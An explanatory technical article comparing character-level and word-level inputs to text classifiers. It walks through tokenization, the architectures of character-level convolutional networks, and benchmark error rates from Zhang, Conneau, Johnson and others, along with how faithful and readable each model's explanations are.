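# Character-level and word-level inputs to text classifiers: accuracy and readable explanations

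## What does it mean to feed a classifier characters instead of words?

Text classification is the task of giving a document one label from a fixed list. A spam filter uses two labels, a news site might sort its articles into five topics, and a shop might separate positive customer reviews from negative ones. A text classifier is a model that does this automatically, using patterns learned from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects documents that already have the right label, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its output matches those labels more often. The developer then tries the model on a test set, which consists of labelled documents not used in training. The usual measure is the error rate, the percentage of test documents the model labels incorrectly.

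A classifier computes with numbers, so text has to be converted into numbers first, and someone has to choose which units of text to convert. This choice is the input level. The units can be bytes, characters, subword tokens (frequent pieces of text, often a word or part of one) or whole words. Words were the default for a long time. When Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) trained networks on only letters, digits and punctuation in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, they wrote that almost all existing techniques worked on words.

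### One review at four levels

Take a short review with a spelling mistake in it: "terible service, never again".

A word-level model that drops the comma, as many do, receives four units: "terible", "service", "never" and "again". It looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary, usually the most frequent words in the training texts. Any vocabulary built from English reviews will contain "service", "never" and "again", but probably not "terible", which would then be an out-of-vocabulary word. Some models replace every such word with one shared "unknown" symbol. Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, represented each one with a row of zeros, so the model gets no information about which word was there.

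Johnson and Zhang counted 1.3 million distinct words in their largest training set, a collection of Amazon reviews, but only 221,000 of those occurred five times or more. They limited the vocabulary to the 30,000 most frequent words, which cover about 98% of the running text. The average review is 91 words long, so this limit leaves out roughly two words per review.

A character-level model receives the same review as 28 characters, counting the comma and the three spaces. It uses an alphabet instead of a list of words, so "terible" is seven letters, one r short of the usual spelling. Zhang and colleagues used an alphabet of 70 entries: 26 letters, 10 digits, 33 other symbols and the new-line character. The input includes the gaps between words, but the model has to learn from the training data that those gaps matter.

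Bytes are the units in which a computer stores text, and each has 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, every unaccented English letter, space and common punctuation mark takes one byte, so our 28-character review is also 28 bytes long. An "é" takes two bytes, a Chinese character usually three and most emoji four. Because a byte-level model has an entry for each of the 256 values, it never encounters an unknown symbol, but it may receive a single character as several bytes.

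Subword tokens fall between letters and words in size, and most current language models use them. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) calls one subword method, Byte Pair Encoding (BPE), the de facto standard. BPE starts from single characters (or bytes) and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. A related method, WordPiece, uses a different statistical criterion to choose which pairs to join, and it also splits new words differently. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what is left. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* gives an example with a toy vocabulary, in which WordPiece splits "hugs" into "hug" and "##s", while BPE splits it into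 "hu" and "##gs". The ## marks a piece that continues a word.

Suppose a small WordPiece vocabulary holds "service", "never", "again", the comma, "ter" and "##ible", and nothing longer that matches the start of "terible". The review then becomes six tokens: ter, ##ible, service, the comma, never, again. Here "##ible" is at least a real English ending, but actual tokenizers often split misspellings into less meaningful pieces. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, uses WordPiece, and *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows it splitting "natuee", a typo for "nature", into nat, ##ue and ##e, which have no evident connection to nature. Tokenizers also differ in how they split the same typo. In *TokSuite* (2025), "doctro" becomes doc and ##tro with the multilingual version of BERT, and do, ct and ro with Meta's Llama-3.2, although both have "doctor" as a single token.

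A smaller vocabulary means longer sequences, as the table shows for the example review. The table's subword vocabulary is the 50,257-token one used by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). But the six-token count comes from the toy vocabulary above.

| Input level | Units in the example review | Size of a typical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
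| Byte | 28 | 256 |
| Character | 28 | 70 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Subword token | 6 | 50,257 (GPT-2) |
| Word | 4 | 30,000 (Johnson and Zhang) |

Real documents are also several times longer in characters than in words. The news items in AG News, a standard test collection, average 45 words or 219 characters, and Johnson and Zhang put the general ratio at about five characters to a word. Longer sequences require more computation. They also put related words further apart. For example, "terible" and "again" start three steps apart in the word sequence and 23 steps apart in the character sequence. Alqahtani and colleagues add that character sequences obscure linguistic structure, which the model then has to recover.

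### Turning units into numbers

The simplest way to write a unit as numbers is a one-hot vector, a list with one position for each entry in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1. With a toy alphabet of six letters in the order b, e, i, l, r, t, the first three letters of the review are

$$t = (0,0,0,0,0,1), \quad e = (0,1,0,0,0,0), \quad r = (0,0,0,0,1,0).$$

With the 70-character alphabet, the whole review becomes a grid of 70 rows and 28 columns. Twenty-five columns each contain a single 1. The other three represent spaces and contain only zeros, because Zhang and colleagues encoded spaces the same way as any symbol outside the alphabet.

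One-hot vectors carry no notion of similarity. "Awful" is exactly as far from "dreadful" as it is from "Tuesday". An embedding fixes this by giving each entry a short list of ordinary numbers, which training can adjust. Here is a table for three words with two numbers each:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| service | (0.1, 0.4) |
| never | (−0.8, 0.3) |
| again | (−0.2, 0.5) |

Multiplying the one-hot vector for "never", (0, 1, 0), by this table gives the middle row, (−0.8, 0.3). In practice, the software looks up the row directly. Words that play similar roles in the task tend to end up with similar rows. Real embeddings are longer. The word-level networks that Zhang and colleagues trained for comparison used 300 numbers per word.

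Characters can have embeddings too. Johnson and Zhang describe a later character-level network with 16 numbers for each character. A word-level model's embedding table has a row for "never" that a person can point to, whereas a character-level model's table has separate rows for n, e, v and r, so any representation of "never" has to form later in the computation, if it forms at all.

### Counting words and sliding filters

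The oldest classifiers that still matter here are linear models on a bag of words. "Bag" means that the model gets the number of times each vocabulary word occurs and nothing about their order. It multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, once for each label:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, $w_{c,j}$ is the weight of that word for label $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the weights for "negative" are 0.1 for "service", 0.9 for "never" and 0.4 for "again", the constant is zero, and the score for "positive" is zero. The review scores 1.4 for "negative", which gives a probability of about 80%. "Terible", the most negative word in the review, adds nothing to the score because the model has no count for it.

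A bag of single words represents "never again" and "again, never" identically. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters that the model counts as one feature, so "never again" can have its own weight. The n-gram models of Zhang and colleagues used the 500,000 most frequent runs of up to five words. Character n-grams work the same way, but typos affect them less. For example, "terible" contains five three-letter runs, and four of them (ter, rib, ibl, ble) also occur in "terrible".

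Raw counts give a lot of weight to words that occur in nearly every document. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each word's count by the natural logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. If "service" occurs in 250 of 1,000 reviews, its count is multiplied by ln 4, or about 1.4. The multiplier is ln 100, or about 4.6, for a word found in only 10 reviews, and ln 1, which is zero, for a word found in every review.

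A convolutional network, or CNN, slides small filters along the sequence instead of starting from counts. Each filter is a grid of weights that covers a few neighbouring units. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers that represent those units, adds up the products and usually sets negative results to zero. A high result means that the text at that position matches the filter's pattern. A step called pooling then keeps the highest result from each stretch of text, and the final layers turn what remains into label scores. Johnson and Zhang used filters three or five words wide. The 2015 character-level network begins with filters seven characters wide and stacks further layers on top. A three-word filter fits on our review in two positions and a seven-character filter in 22, one of which covers "terible" exactly.

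### The eight datasets

Much of the debate about characters and words relies on eight labelled text datasets that Zhang and colleagues assembled for their 2015 paper. They built them because most public datasets were small, and convolutional networks tend to need a lot of training data, especially with input as raw as single characters. The table gives the size of each of the eight datasets, along with average text lengths from Johnson and Zhang.

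| Dataset | Task | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average words | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | 45 | 219 |
| Sogou News | News topic, romanised Chinese | 5 | 450,000 | 60,000 | 578 | 2,709 |
| DBpedia | Type of Wikipedia subject | 14 | 560,000 | 70,000 | 55 | 298 |
| Yelp polarity | Positive or negative review | 2 | 560,000 | 38,000 | 153 | 710 |
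| Yelp full | Star rating | 5 | 650,000 | 50,000 | 155 | 718 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Question topic | 10 | 1,400,000 | 60,000 | 112 | 519 |
| Amazon full | Star rating | 5 | 3,000,000 | 650,000 | 93 | 441 |
| Amazon polarity | Positive or negative review | 2 | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 91 | 432 |

Four of the tasks classify text by topic and four by sentiment. The texts also differ in how carefully people wrote them. AG News uses only the title and description of each article, and DBpedia uses the title and abstract of each Wikipedia entry, so both are short and edited. The Amazon reviews are closer to unedited everyday writing.

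Sogou differs from the other datasets because Zhang and colleagues converted its Chinese articles into Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, so that they could run their English models on it unchanged. A "character" in this dataset is therefore a Latin letter, not a Chinese character. The conversion also used a program that splits Chinese into words, so the text already contained some knowledge of words before the character-level model received it.

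Error rates can't be compared across datasets. Within each dataset, every label has the same number of documents, so random guessing gets 50% wrong on the two polarity tasks, 80% on the star ratings and about 93% on DBpedia. Star ratings are also harder, since even a careful human reader would often mistake a three-star review for a four-star one. The test sets differ in size by a factor of more than 80, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points between two models is 23 documents on AG News and 1,950 on Amazon full.

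### What counts as an explanation

An error rate measures how often a classifier is wrong, but it doesn't explain to the person who wrote the review why the classifier labeled it "negative". The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the output. One simple way to compute an attribution is to delete that part and run the model again. Removing "never" from the review lowers the linear model's score for "negative" from 1.4 to 0.5 and the probability from 80% to about 62%, so the attribution for "never" is about 18 percentage points.

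The explanation unit is the piece of text that receives one score. It often matches the input level, but doesn't have to. For a character-level model, a developer could score each of the 28 characters, or add up the seven scores in "terible" and report one number for the word, though that sum may not be meaningful.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. If someone explained the linear model's decision by highlighting "terible", nearly everyone would accept that, since it's the word a human would pick. But the explanation would be unfaithful, because the model has no entry for "terible" and would have given the same answer without it. A character-level network, on the other hand, might have responded to the letters "ibl" and to the comma and the space after it. A list of those fragments would be faithful,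 but most readers wouldn't know what to do with it.

People often describe the choice of input level as a trade-off in which characters make a classifier more accurate and words make its decisions easier to follow. Do characters improve accuracy, and if so, on which texts and by how much? Are the explanations from word-level input faithful as well as readable?

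## How does a network classify text from letters alone?

Two convolutional networks did the most to show that a classifier can work from characters. Zhang and colleagues published the first in 2015, with six convolutional layers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, by Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), increased the number to 29. Transformers, a later type of network, have since replaced convolutional networks in most work on text. These two are still useful for seeing how a model gets from letters to a topic or a star rating, because you can work out nearly every step by hand.

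### From text to a grid

The 2015 network takes exactly 1,014 characters. Zhang and colleagues ignored anything beyond that limit, and the unused positions in a shorter text contain zeros. Most reviews and news items fit, but the Sogou articles are long, and only about 37% of an average one fits.

The input is a one-hot grid of 70 rows and 1,014 columns. The alphabet that Zhang and colleagues printed lists the hyphen twice, so it has only 69 different characters. The basic version treats "A" and "a" as the same letter. An "é" or an emoji gets the same column of zeros as a space, so a character-level model can have unknown symbols too, though they are rare in English.

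The network also receives the text in reverse. The review "terible service, never again" becomes "niaga reven ,ecivres elbiret", with the final "n" now at position 1. Reversal puts the end of every text in the same place, whatever its length, which matters because the network's final layers have separate weights for each part of the input. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015), an early report on the same network, takes the idea from LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one unit at a time.

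### Seven letters at a time

Take one row of the grid, with inputs $g$, and a first-layer filter with weights $f(1)$ to $f(k)$, where $k$ is its width. The result at position $y$ is

$$h(y) = \sum_{x=1}^{k} f(x)\, g(y - x + k)$$

With $k = 7$, the result at position 1 is $f(1)g(7) + f(2)g(6) + \dots + f(7)g(1)$. The filter has a separate set of weights for each of the 70 rows, and the network adds the 70 results. The formula applies the filter's weights in reverse order, and the input is also reversed, so the weights end up in normal reading order.

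With one-hot columns, the multiplication picks out one weight for each of the seven characters under the filter, and the result is the sum of those weights. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for "t" in first place, "e" in second place, and so on through "terible", and 0 for everything else. The misspelling scores 7. The correct spelling scores 5, because the last five letters of "errible" line up with the filter. "Service" scores 3. Trained filters are much messier, with positive and negative weights for many letters at once, but they work the same way.

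The larger of the two versions that Zhang and colleagues built has 1,024 filters in every convolutional layer, and the smaller has 256. A seven-wide filter fits into 1,014 positions in 1,008 ways, so the first layer of the large version turns the grid into one with 1,024 rows and 1,008 columns. After zeroing the negative results, the network applies max-pooling to three neighbours at a time:

$$h(y) = \max\{\,g(3y-2),\; g(3y-1),\; g(3y)\,\}$$

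Pooling each group of three positions into one result cuts the length to a third and discards which position the result came from. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could not train networks with more than six layers without pooling.

Five more convolutional layers follow, and two of them also have a pooling step.

| Layer | Filter width | Length after filtering | Length after pooling | Characters covered by one position |
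|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,008 | 336 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 330 | 110 | 33 |
| 3 | 3 | 108 | no pooling | 51 |
| 4 | 3 | 106 | no pooling | 69 |
| 5 | 3 | 104 | no pooling | 87 |
| 6 | 3 | 102 | 34 | 123 |

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the final length, (1,014 − 96)/27 = 34, which agrees with the table. The divisor is 27 because each of the three pooling steps divides the length by 3. The filters trim the equivalent of 96 characters from the ends: 6 in the first layer, 6 × 3 in the second and 2 × 9 in each of the other four.

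The last column of the table comes from similar arithmetic. A first-layer result covers seven characters, and pooling three neighbours brings that to nine. Neighbouring positions are now three characters apart, so a seven-wide filter adds 6 × 3 = 18 characters and the next pooling step adds 2 × 3 = 6, which makes 33. Positions are then nine characters apart, so the four three-wide filters and the last pooling step each add 2 × 9 = 18 characters, for a total of 123, or roughly 25 English words.

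The 34 final positions start 27 characters apart, so they overlap a lot, and together they cover all 1,014 characters exactly. The first position covers the whole example review. The second covers only the opening "t" of the review, and the other 32 cover only zeros.

The remaining 34 × 1,024 = 34,816 numbers go through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first two layers have 2,048 outputs each, and the last has one output per label. During training, dropout randomly switches off half of the values between these layers so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Only the fully connected layers can combine a phrase at the start of a long review with one at the end. They also hold most of the network's weights. In the small version, the first fully connected layer alone has 8.9 million of about 11 million.

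### Do the layers find words?

Filters in later layers cover more text, so they could respond to longer patterns. A first-layer filter could respond to "never". A second-layer filter, which covers 27 characters before pooling, could respond to "never" followed shortly by "again". A sixth-layer filter could respond to a complaint about service that ends in a promise not to come back. Zhang and LeCun hypothesised that their network learned such a hierarchy, from words to phrases to sentences, but training doesn't require it because the only target is the correct label.

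The evidence in the 2015 paper is a picture of 12 first-layer filters, chosen at random from a network trained on DBpedia. Each filter appears as a grid of seven positions by 70 characters, with white for large positive weights, black for large negative ones and grey for weights near zero. The weights vary more across the letters than across the other characters, and Zhang and LeCun found the same pattern on all their datasets. They took it as a sign that the network had learned to rely more on letters.

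That is probably right, but part of the contrast may arise because "{" hardly ever appears in the training texts. A character's weights change only when that character appears, so the weights for "{" stay close to the small random values they started with. The picture also doesn't list the strings that produce each filter's highest result, and it leaves out the other five convolutional layers, so we can't tell from it whether the network has anything like a detector for "never".

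*Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015) describes a related network that applies character filters to one word at a time and then predicts the next word. Its designers expected each filter to detect a morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as "un-" or "-ing". The strings that produced the highest filter outputs were generally not valid morphemes, but the network did learn to separate the beginnings of words from the endings.

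### Twenty-nine layers

Conneau and colleagues kept the limit of 1,014 characters but replaced the one-hot columns with embeddings of 16 numbers per character, including a separate embedding for the space. Every filter is only three positions wide. The first layer has 64 filters, and blocks of two convolutional layers follow it. Batch normalization follows each layer in a block and rescales its results to a standard range. At three points the network halves the length of the sequence and doubles the number of filters, from 64 to 128, 256 and then 512.

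Narrow filters can cover long strings if you stack them. One layer of three-wide filters covers three characters, and each additional layer adds two, so three layers cover seven characters, the same as a single first-layer filter in the 2015 network. The stack sets negative results to zero three times instead of once, which lets it represent more complicated combinations of letters.

After the last block, the network has 512 features at each of about 127 positions. K-max pooling then keeps the *k* highest results for each feature, in their original order. With *k* = 3, the results 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 2.1 would become 1.5, 0.9 and 2.1. Conneau and colleagues used *k* = 8, which leaves 512 × 8 = 4,096 numbers for the three fully connected layers. Pooling selects the strongest matches wherever they occur in the text, whereas the 2015 network has separate weights for each of its 34 final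 positions.

The deeper network was also quicker to train. Conneau and colleagues' 29-layer network took at most seven hours per pass through the training data, even on the largest datasets. Zhang and LeCun had reported about five days per pass for their large network on the Amazon reviews.

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, looked for the hierarchy that Zhang and LeCun had hypothesised. They trained a small version of the Conneau network on AG News, DBpedia and Yelp polarity. For each filter, they collected the ten training sentences that produced the highest average output and split them into morphemes, words and phrases. They repeated each piece until it was as long as an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball") and ran that through the network. They described the filter by the three pieces that produced its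 highest outputs.

Na and colleagues' method described each filter with three pieces of text. It gave "1999", "1969" and "1992" for one filter in the lowest layer, "soft", "software" and "wi" for one in the next layer, and phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place" for one in the top layer. The lowest layer had more morphemes and words and fewer phrases than the higher layers, as you would expect if the network builds phrases out of shorter strings. Sentences containing a filter's three pieces also activated it more than random sentences did. But the method could only return morphemes, words and phrases, so it would have described a filter with proper words even if the filter responded to half a word and a comma.

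### Why depth helps letters more than words

Conneau and colleagues trained their network at several depths, and the table shows their results on Yelp full. These versions halve the sequence length by moving a filter two positions at a time, and the values in the third column follow from that design.

| Convolutional layers | Weights in those layers | Characters covered by one final position | Error rate on Yelp full |
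|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.2 million | 49 | 37.63% |
| 17 | 4.3 million | 109 | 36.10% |
| 29 | 4.6 million | 145 | 35.28% |
| 49 | 7.8 million | 261 | 37.41% |

Going from 9 layers to 29 lowers the error rate by 2.35 percentage points, which means 1,175 fewer errors on the 50,000 Yelp test reviews. Conneau and colleagues tried three ways of halving the length on all eight datasets, and 29 layers did better than 9 in all 24 combinations. The smaller steps, from 9 to 17 and from 17 to 29, also helped in nearly all of the 48 comparisons. They mention two exceptions, but their table of results has five, none larger than 0.1 points.

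Covering more text at each position can't be the only reason deeper networks do better. A final position in the 9-layer network covers 49 characters, against 123 in the 2015 network. Yet the 9-layer network had a slightly lower error rate on Yelp full than the best version of the 2015 one, 37.63% against 37.95%, even though Zhang and colleagues had trained that version with extra texts in which they swapped words for synonyms.

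*Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (Le, Cerisara and Denis, 2017) compares shallow and deep networks on both letters and words. The shallow network has one layer of filters in three widths and keeps only each filter's highest result in the whole text. The deep network adapts DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the results of all earlier layers in its block. The table gives error rates in percent. The deep network's results are from the best version for each input, with 32 layers for letters and 20 for words.

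| Dataset | Letters, shallow | Letters, deep | Words, shallow | Words, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Yelp polarity | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Yelp full | 39.7 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| DBpedia | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Greater depth lowered the letter-level network's error rate on every dataset, but the word-level network's error rate stayed the same on DBpedia and rose slightly on the other three. A word-level network with 32 layers got 36.4% wrong on Yelp full, which was worse than the one with 20.

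I think the likeliest explanation is that the two networks start from different places.

A word-level filter three words wide covers "service never again" in one step, and each of those words already has its own embedding. Le and colleagues began with embeddings that other researchers had trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A character-level filter of the same width covers only three letters, such as "nev". Further layers have to distinguish "never" from "fever" and "lever", and learn that "awful" and "dreadful" have similar meanings although they share little more than an ending.

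Sequence length also matters. After being halved three times, an average AG News item still has about 27 character positions but only five or six word positions, so further layers in a word-level network have little left to combine. Le and colleagues suggest that these short sequences may be why depth doesn't help with words, but they say the reason is still unclear.

They also conclude that a character-level model must be very deep, which is a stronger claim than their own results support. Their shallow character-level network used filters 15, 20 and 25 characters wide, enough to span three to five words, and its error rate on AG News was 9.3%, against 12.8% for the six-layer network from 2015. Depth improved accuracy by only about half a point on Yelp polarity and DBpedia, but by 3.8 points on Yelp full and 3.2 on Yahoo! Answers. The deep networks took two to four days to train, and the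 shallow ones took between ten hours and a day.

### Why 49 layers did worse

At 49 layers, the error rate on Yelp full went back up from 35.28% to 37.41%. Overfitting, in which a network memorises its training texts and then does badly on new ones, does not explain this increase. An overfitted network has a low error rate on its training texts, but here that rate also rose, from 29.57% to 35.54%.

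In principle, a 49-layer network should do at least as well as a 29-layer one, because adding 20 layers that pass their input along unchanged would leave the predictions exactly the same. Training doesn't find a solution that good, even though one exists. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) made this argument about image classifiers in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, after running into the same problem. Their plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one with 18 layers.

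Conneau and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. Training uses gradients to adjust each weight, computing them backwards from the output, layer by layer. If they shrink at every step, the lowest layers hardly learn. Conneau and colleagues cite the image work by He and colleagues, who had argued that vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. He and colleagues had checked their gradients and found them healthy, thanks to batch normalization. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the reason for later study. The 49-layer text network also used batch normalization, so vanishing gradients are a doubtful explanation there too.

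The remedy from image classification is a shortcut connection, which adds a block's input $x$ to its output $F(x)$:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

With a shortcut, a block only has to push $F(x)$ to zero to pass its input along unchanged. Shortcuts reduced the 34-layer image network's error rate to 25.03%. On Yelp full, they reduced the 49-layer network's error rate from 37.41% to 36.15%, but raised the error rates of the shallower networks to 40.27% at 9 layers, 39.18% at 17 and 36.01% at 29. The 29-layer network without shortcuts still had the lowest error rate.

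Conneau and colleagues reported results for the 49-layer network on this dataset only. Londt, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Character-level Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, later found a similar limit on AG News. They used an automated search to build and train 14,848 character-level networks, and accuracy rose up to about 20 convolutional layers and then fell. Those networks had no shortcuts, and each trained for only ten passes on a quarter of the data, which may have put the deepest ones at a disadvantage. The search's best design was wide as well as deep, with filters of different widths side by side in its early layers. It had about half as many weights as the 29-layer network, and after full training its error rate was 9.28%, against 8.73% for the 29-layer network.

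## On which benchmarks do character-level models score higher?

In 2015, character-level networks had the lowest error rates on the four largest of the eight datasets. By the end of 2016, word-level models had lower error rates on all eight.

The table gives error rates in percent. The first three columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran linear models, word-level networks and character-level networks on the same data. The fourth is the 29-layer character-level network of Conneau and colleagues. The last two are word-level models: fastText, a very fast linear classifier that Joulin, Grave and colleagues presented in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), and the shallow CNN of Johnson and Zhang.

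| Dataset | Words, linear (2015) | Words, network (2015) | Characters, 6 layers (2015) | Characters, 29 layers (2016) | Words, fastText (2016) | Words, shallow CNN (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7.64 | 8.55 | 9.51 | 8.67 | 7.5 | 6.57 |
| Sogou News | 2.81 | 4.39 | 4.88 | 3.18 | 3.2 | 1.89 |
| DBpedia | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Yelp polarity | 4.36 | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.28 | 4.3 | 2.90 |
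| Yelp full | 40.14 | 39.58 | 37.95 | 35.28 | 36.1 | 32.39 |
| Yahoo! Answers | 28.96 | 28.84 | 28.80 | 26.57 | 27.7 | 24.85 |
| Amazon full | 44.74 | 40.57 | 40.43 | 37.00 | 39.8 | 36.24 |
| Amazon polarity | 7.98 | 5.51 | 4.93 | 4.28 | 5.4 | 3.79 |

The results in the first four columns look slightly better than they should, because each research group tried several versions of a model and the table shows whichever version made the fewest test errors on each dataset. Johnson and Zhang's results don't have this advantage, because they chose their settings on 10,000 texts held out from the training data.

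### The four wins in 2015

Character-level models had their clearest win on Amazon polarity, where the error rate was 4.93%, compared with 5.51% for the best word-level CNN. That is 2,320 fewer mistakes on 400,000 reviews. On Yelp full, they led by 1.63 percentage points, or 815 of 50,000 reviews.

The other two wins are much smaller. On Amazon full, the character-level network was almost two points ahead of the best word-level CNN, but only 0.14 points ahead of a word-level LSTM. On Yahoo! Answers, it beat the best word-level CNN by 0.04 points, or 24 questions out of 60,000, and a linear model using TF-IDF-weighted counts of single words by 0.16 points. With a test set of that size, chance alone can easily move an error rate of 29% by 0.2 points.

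All four winning networks also had some help from words, because Zhang and colleagues trained them on extra texts with synonyms from a thesaurus. They did the same for half of their word-level CNNs, but not for the LSTM or the linear models. If you leave out every model with thesaurus training, the results change:

- On Yahoo! Answers, characters lose. Their lowest error rate is 29.55%, against 28.96% for the linear model.
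- On Amazon full, the lead over the LSTM shrinks from 0.14 points to 0.04.
- On Amazon polarity, characters still win, by 5.50% to 5.84%.
- On Yelp full, they still win too, by 38.40% to 40.14%.

The size of the lead also depends on the version of the character-level network. On Yelp full, the character-level network with the lowest error rate was a small one that distinguished capital letters. The large one that ignored capitals, also with thesaurus training, had an error rate only 0.28 points lower than that of the best word-level network.

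Word n-grams scored highest on the other four datasets. On AG News their error rate was 7.64%, against 9.51% for the best character-level network, a difference of 142 articles out of 7,600. (The 12.8% in the previous section is for a version that ignored capitalization and was trained without a thesaurus.) Word-level CNNs also did better than character-level ones on all four.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that dataset size determines which kind of model does better, with n-gram models remaining strong up to several hundred thousand training texts and character-level networks starting to do better only when there are several million. In the results, word-level models scored higher on every dataset with 560,000 training texts or fewer, and character-level models scored higher on every dataset with 650,000 or more.

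But dataset size can't be the whole explanation. Yelp polarity and Yelp full contain reviews from the same site and differ by only 90,000 training texts. Plain n-grams had the lowest error rate on Yelp polarity, but on Yelp full their error rate was 43.74%, worse than the 42.01% from counting single words. Adding information about word order should not make a linear model worse, so the n-gram model was probably a weak baseline for star ratings. A year later, fastText, another linear model that uses n-grams, had an error rate of 36.1% on Yelp full, lower than any of the character-level networks from 2015.

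### Characters improve, and words catch up

A 29-layer character-level network published by Conneau and colleagues in June 2016 had lower error rates than all the 2015 models on six of the eight datasets. On Amazon full, it cut the error rate from 40.43% to 37.00%, or about 22,000 fewer mistakes, without using a thesaurus. Its lead over n-grams was small on two of the six, with only 14 fewer articles misclassified on DBpedia and about 30 fewer reviews on Yelp polarity. N-grams still had lower error rates on AG News and Sogou.

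The same month, *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reported a word-level model with error rates of 36.4% on Amazon full and 24.2% on Yahoo! Answers, both lower than the 29-layer network's. The model reads each sentence word by word in both directions, weights each word, and sums the weighted words to represent the sentence. It then does the same with the sentences to represent the document. Conneau and colleagues included both numbers in their table of earlier results. They acknowledged that their network did worse on Yahoo! Answers and suggested that the hierarchical design suits texts with several sentences, but they didn't mention that their network also did worse on Amazon full, by 0.6 points.

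The weights, known as attention, account for only a small part of that result. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with plain averages, the error rate rose to 37.1% on Amazon full, level with the 29-layer network, and to 24.8% on Yahoo! Answers, still lower than that network's rate.

fastText is far simpler than any of these networks. It gives each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, an embedding of only 10 numbers. It averages the embeddings of everything in the text and passes the average to a linear classifier:

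$$p = f(BAx)$$

Here $x$ contains each word's or pair's share of the text's features, $A$ is the table of embeddings, $B$ turns the average into one score per label, and $f$ turns the scores into probabilities. With the toy embeddings from earlier, "service", "never" and "again" average to (−0.3, 0.4). As with any bag of words, only the pairs give information about word order. To save memory, fastText uses a fixed formula to assign the pairs to 10 million slots, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a slot.

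This was enough for fastText to beat the best character-level networks of 2015 on all of the eight datasets except Amazon polarity. It did better than the 29-layer network on AG News, about as well on Sogou and Yelp polarity, and 0.8 to 2.8 points worse on the four largest datasets. So the deeper character-level network had an advantage over a simple word-level model when there was a lot of training data.

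This advantage required much more training time, though. One pass through the Amazon polarity training data took fastText 10 seconds on an ordinary processor with 20 threads, while the character-level networks took hours or days on a graphics card. Joulin and colleagues noted that newer software could make the 2015 network about ten times faster. They also questioned whether tasks as simple as sentiment classification are a good test of deep networks.

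### Johnson and Zhang's comparison

In 2016, Johnson and Zhang tested the shallow word-level CNNs they had built for smaller datasets on all eight large ones and compared the results with those of the 29-layer network. Their best model had a lower error rate on every dataset, by 2.1 percentage points on AG News, 2.9 on Yelp full and 0.76 on Amazon full.

The model has two stages. In the first, four small networks each take a stretch of five or nine words and learn to predict the words in the neighbouring stretches. This needs no labels, and Johnson and Zhang used only the texts in each dataset's training set. In the second stage, a CNN with one convolutional layer takes the words and the four networks' outputs as input and learns to predict the labels.

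The character-level network had no equivalent of the first stage, so part of the difference between the two models comes from the training method and not from the choice of words over characters. Fortunately, Johnson and Zhang also reported results for the CNN alone. On the four smaller datasets it still made 13% to 31% fewer errors than the 29-layer network. On the four larger ones the advantage almost disappears:

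- Yelp full: 34.21% for words, 35.28% for characters
- Yahoo! Answers: 26.06% for words, 26.57% for characters
- Amazon polarity: 4.27% for words, 4.28% for characters
- Amazon full: 37.51% for words, 37.00% for characters

I find this more informative than the headline result. It supports Zhang and colleagues' idea, which they proposed on weaker evidence, that character-level networks need a lot of data. With a few million training texts, a deep network that takes letters as input can do about as well as a one-layer network that takes words.

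Johnson and Zhang cautioned that their report is not a rigorous comparison. They copied the character-level error rates from Conneau and colleagues instead of training that network themselves. The character-level network's input was also limited to 1,014 characters, while the word-level CNN received whole documents, and nobody knows how much that limit affected accuracy.

The character-level model's length limit can't explain all of the word-level model's lead. Very few AG News items and DBpedia entries exceed the limit, yet the full word-level model still made 24% fewer errors on AG News and 35% fewer on DBpedia. Sogou's long articles lose more than half of their text, so some of the word-level model's lead there may well come from the extra text it receives.

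The word-level CNN was also much faster. It classified the 50,000 Yelp full test reviews in 72 seconds, or 6 seconds without the first stage, while Johnson and Zhang's implementation of the 29-layer network took 700 seconds. A word-level model has fewer units to process, and a shallow one has fewer layers to compute in sequence.

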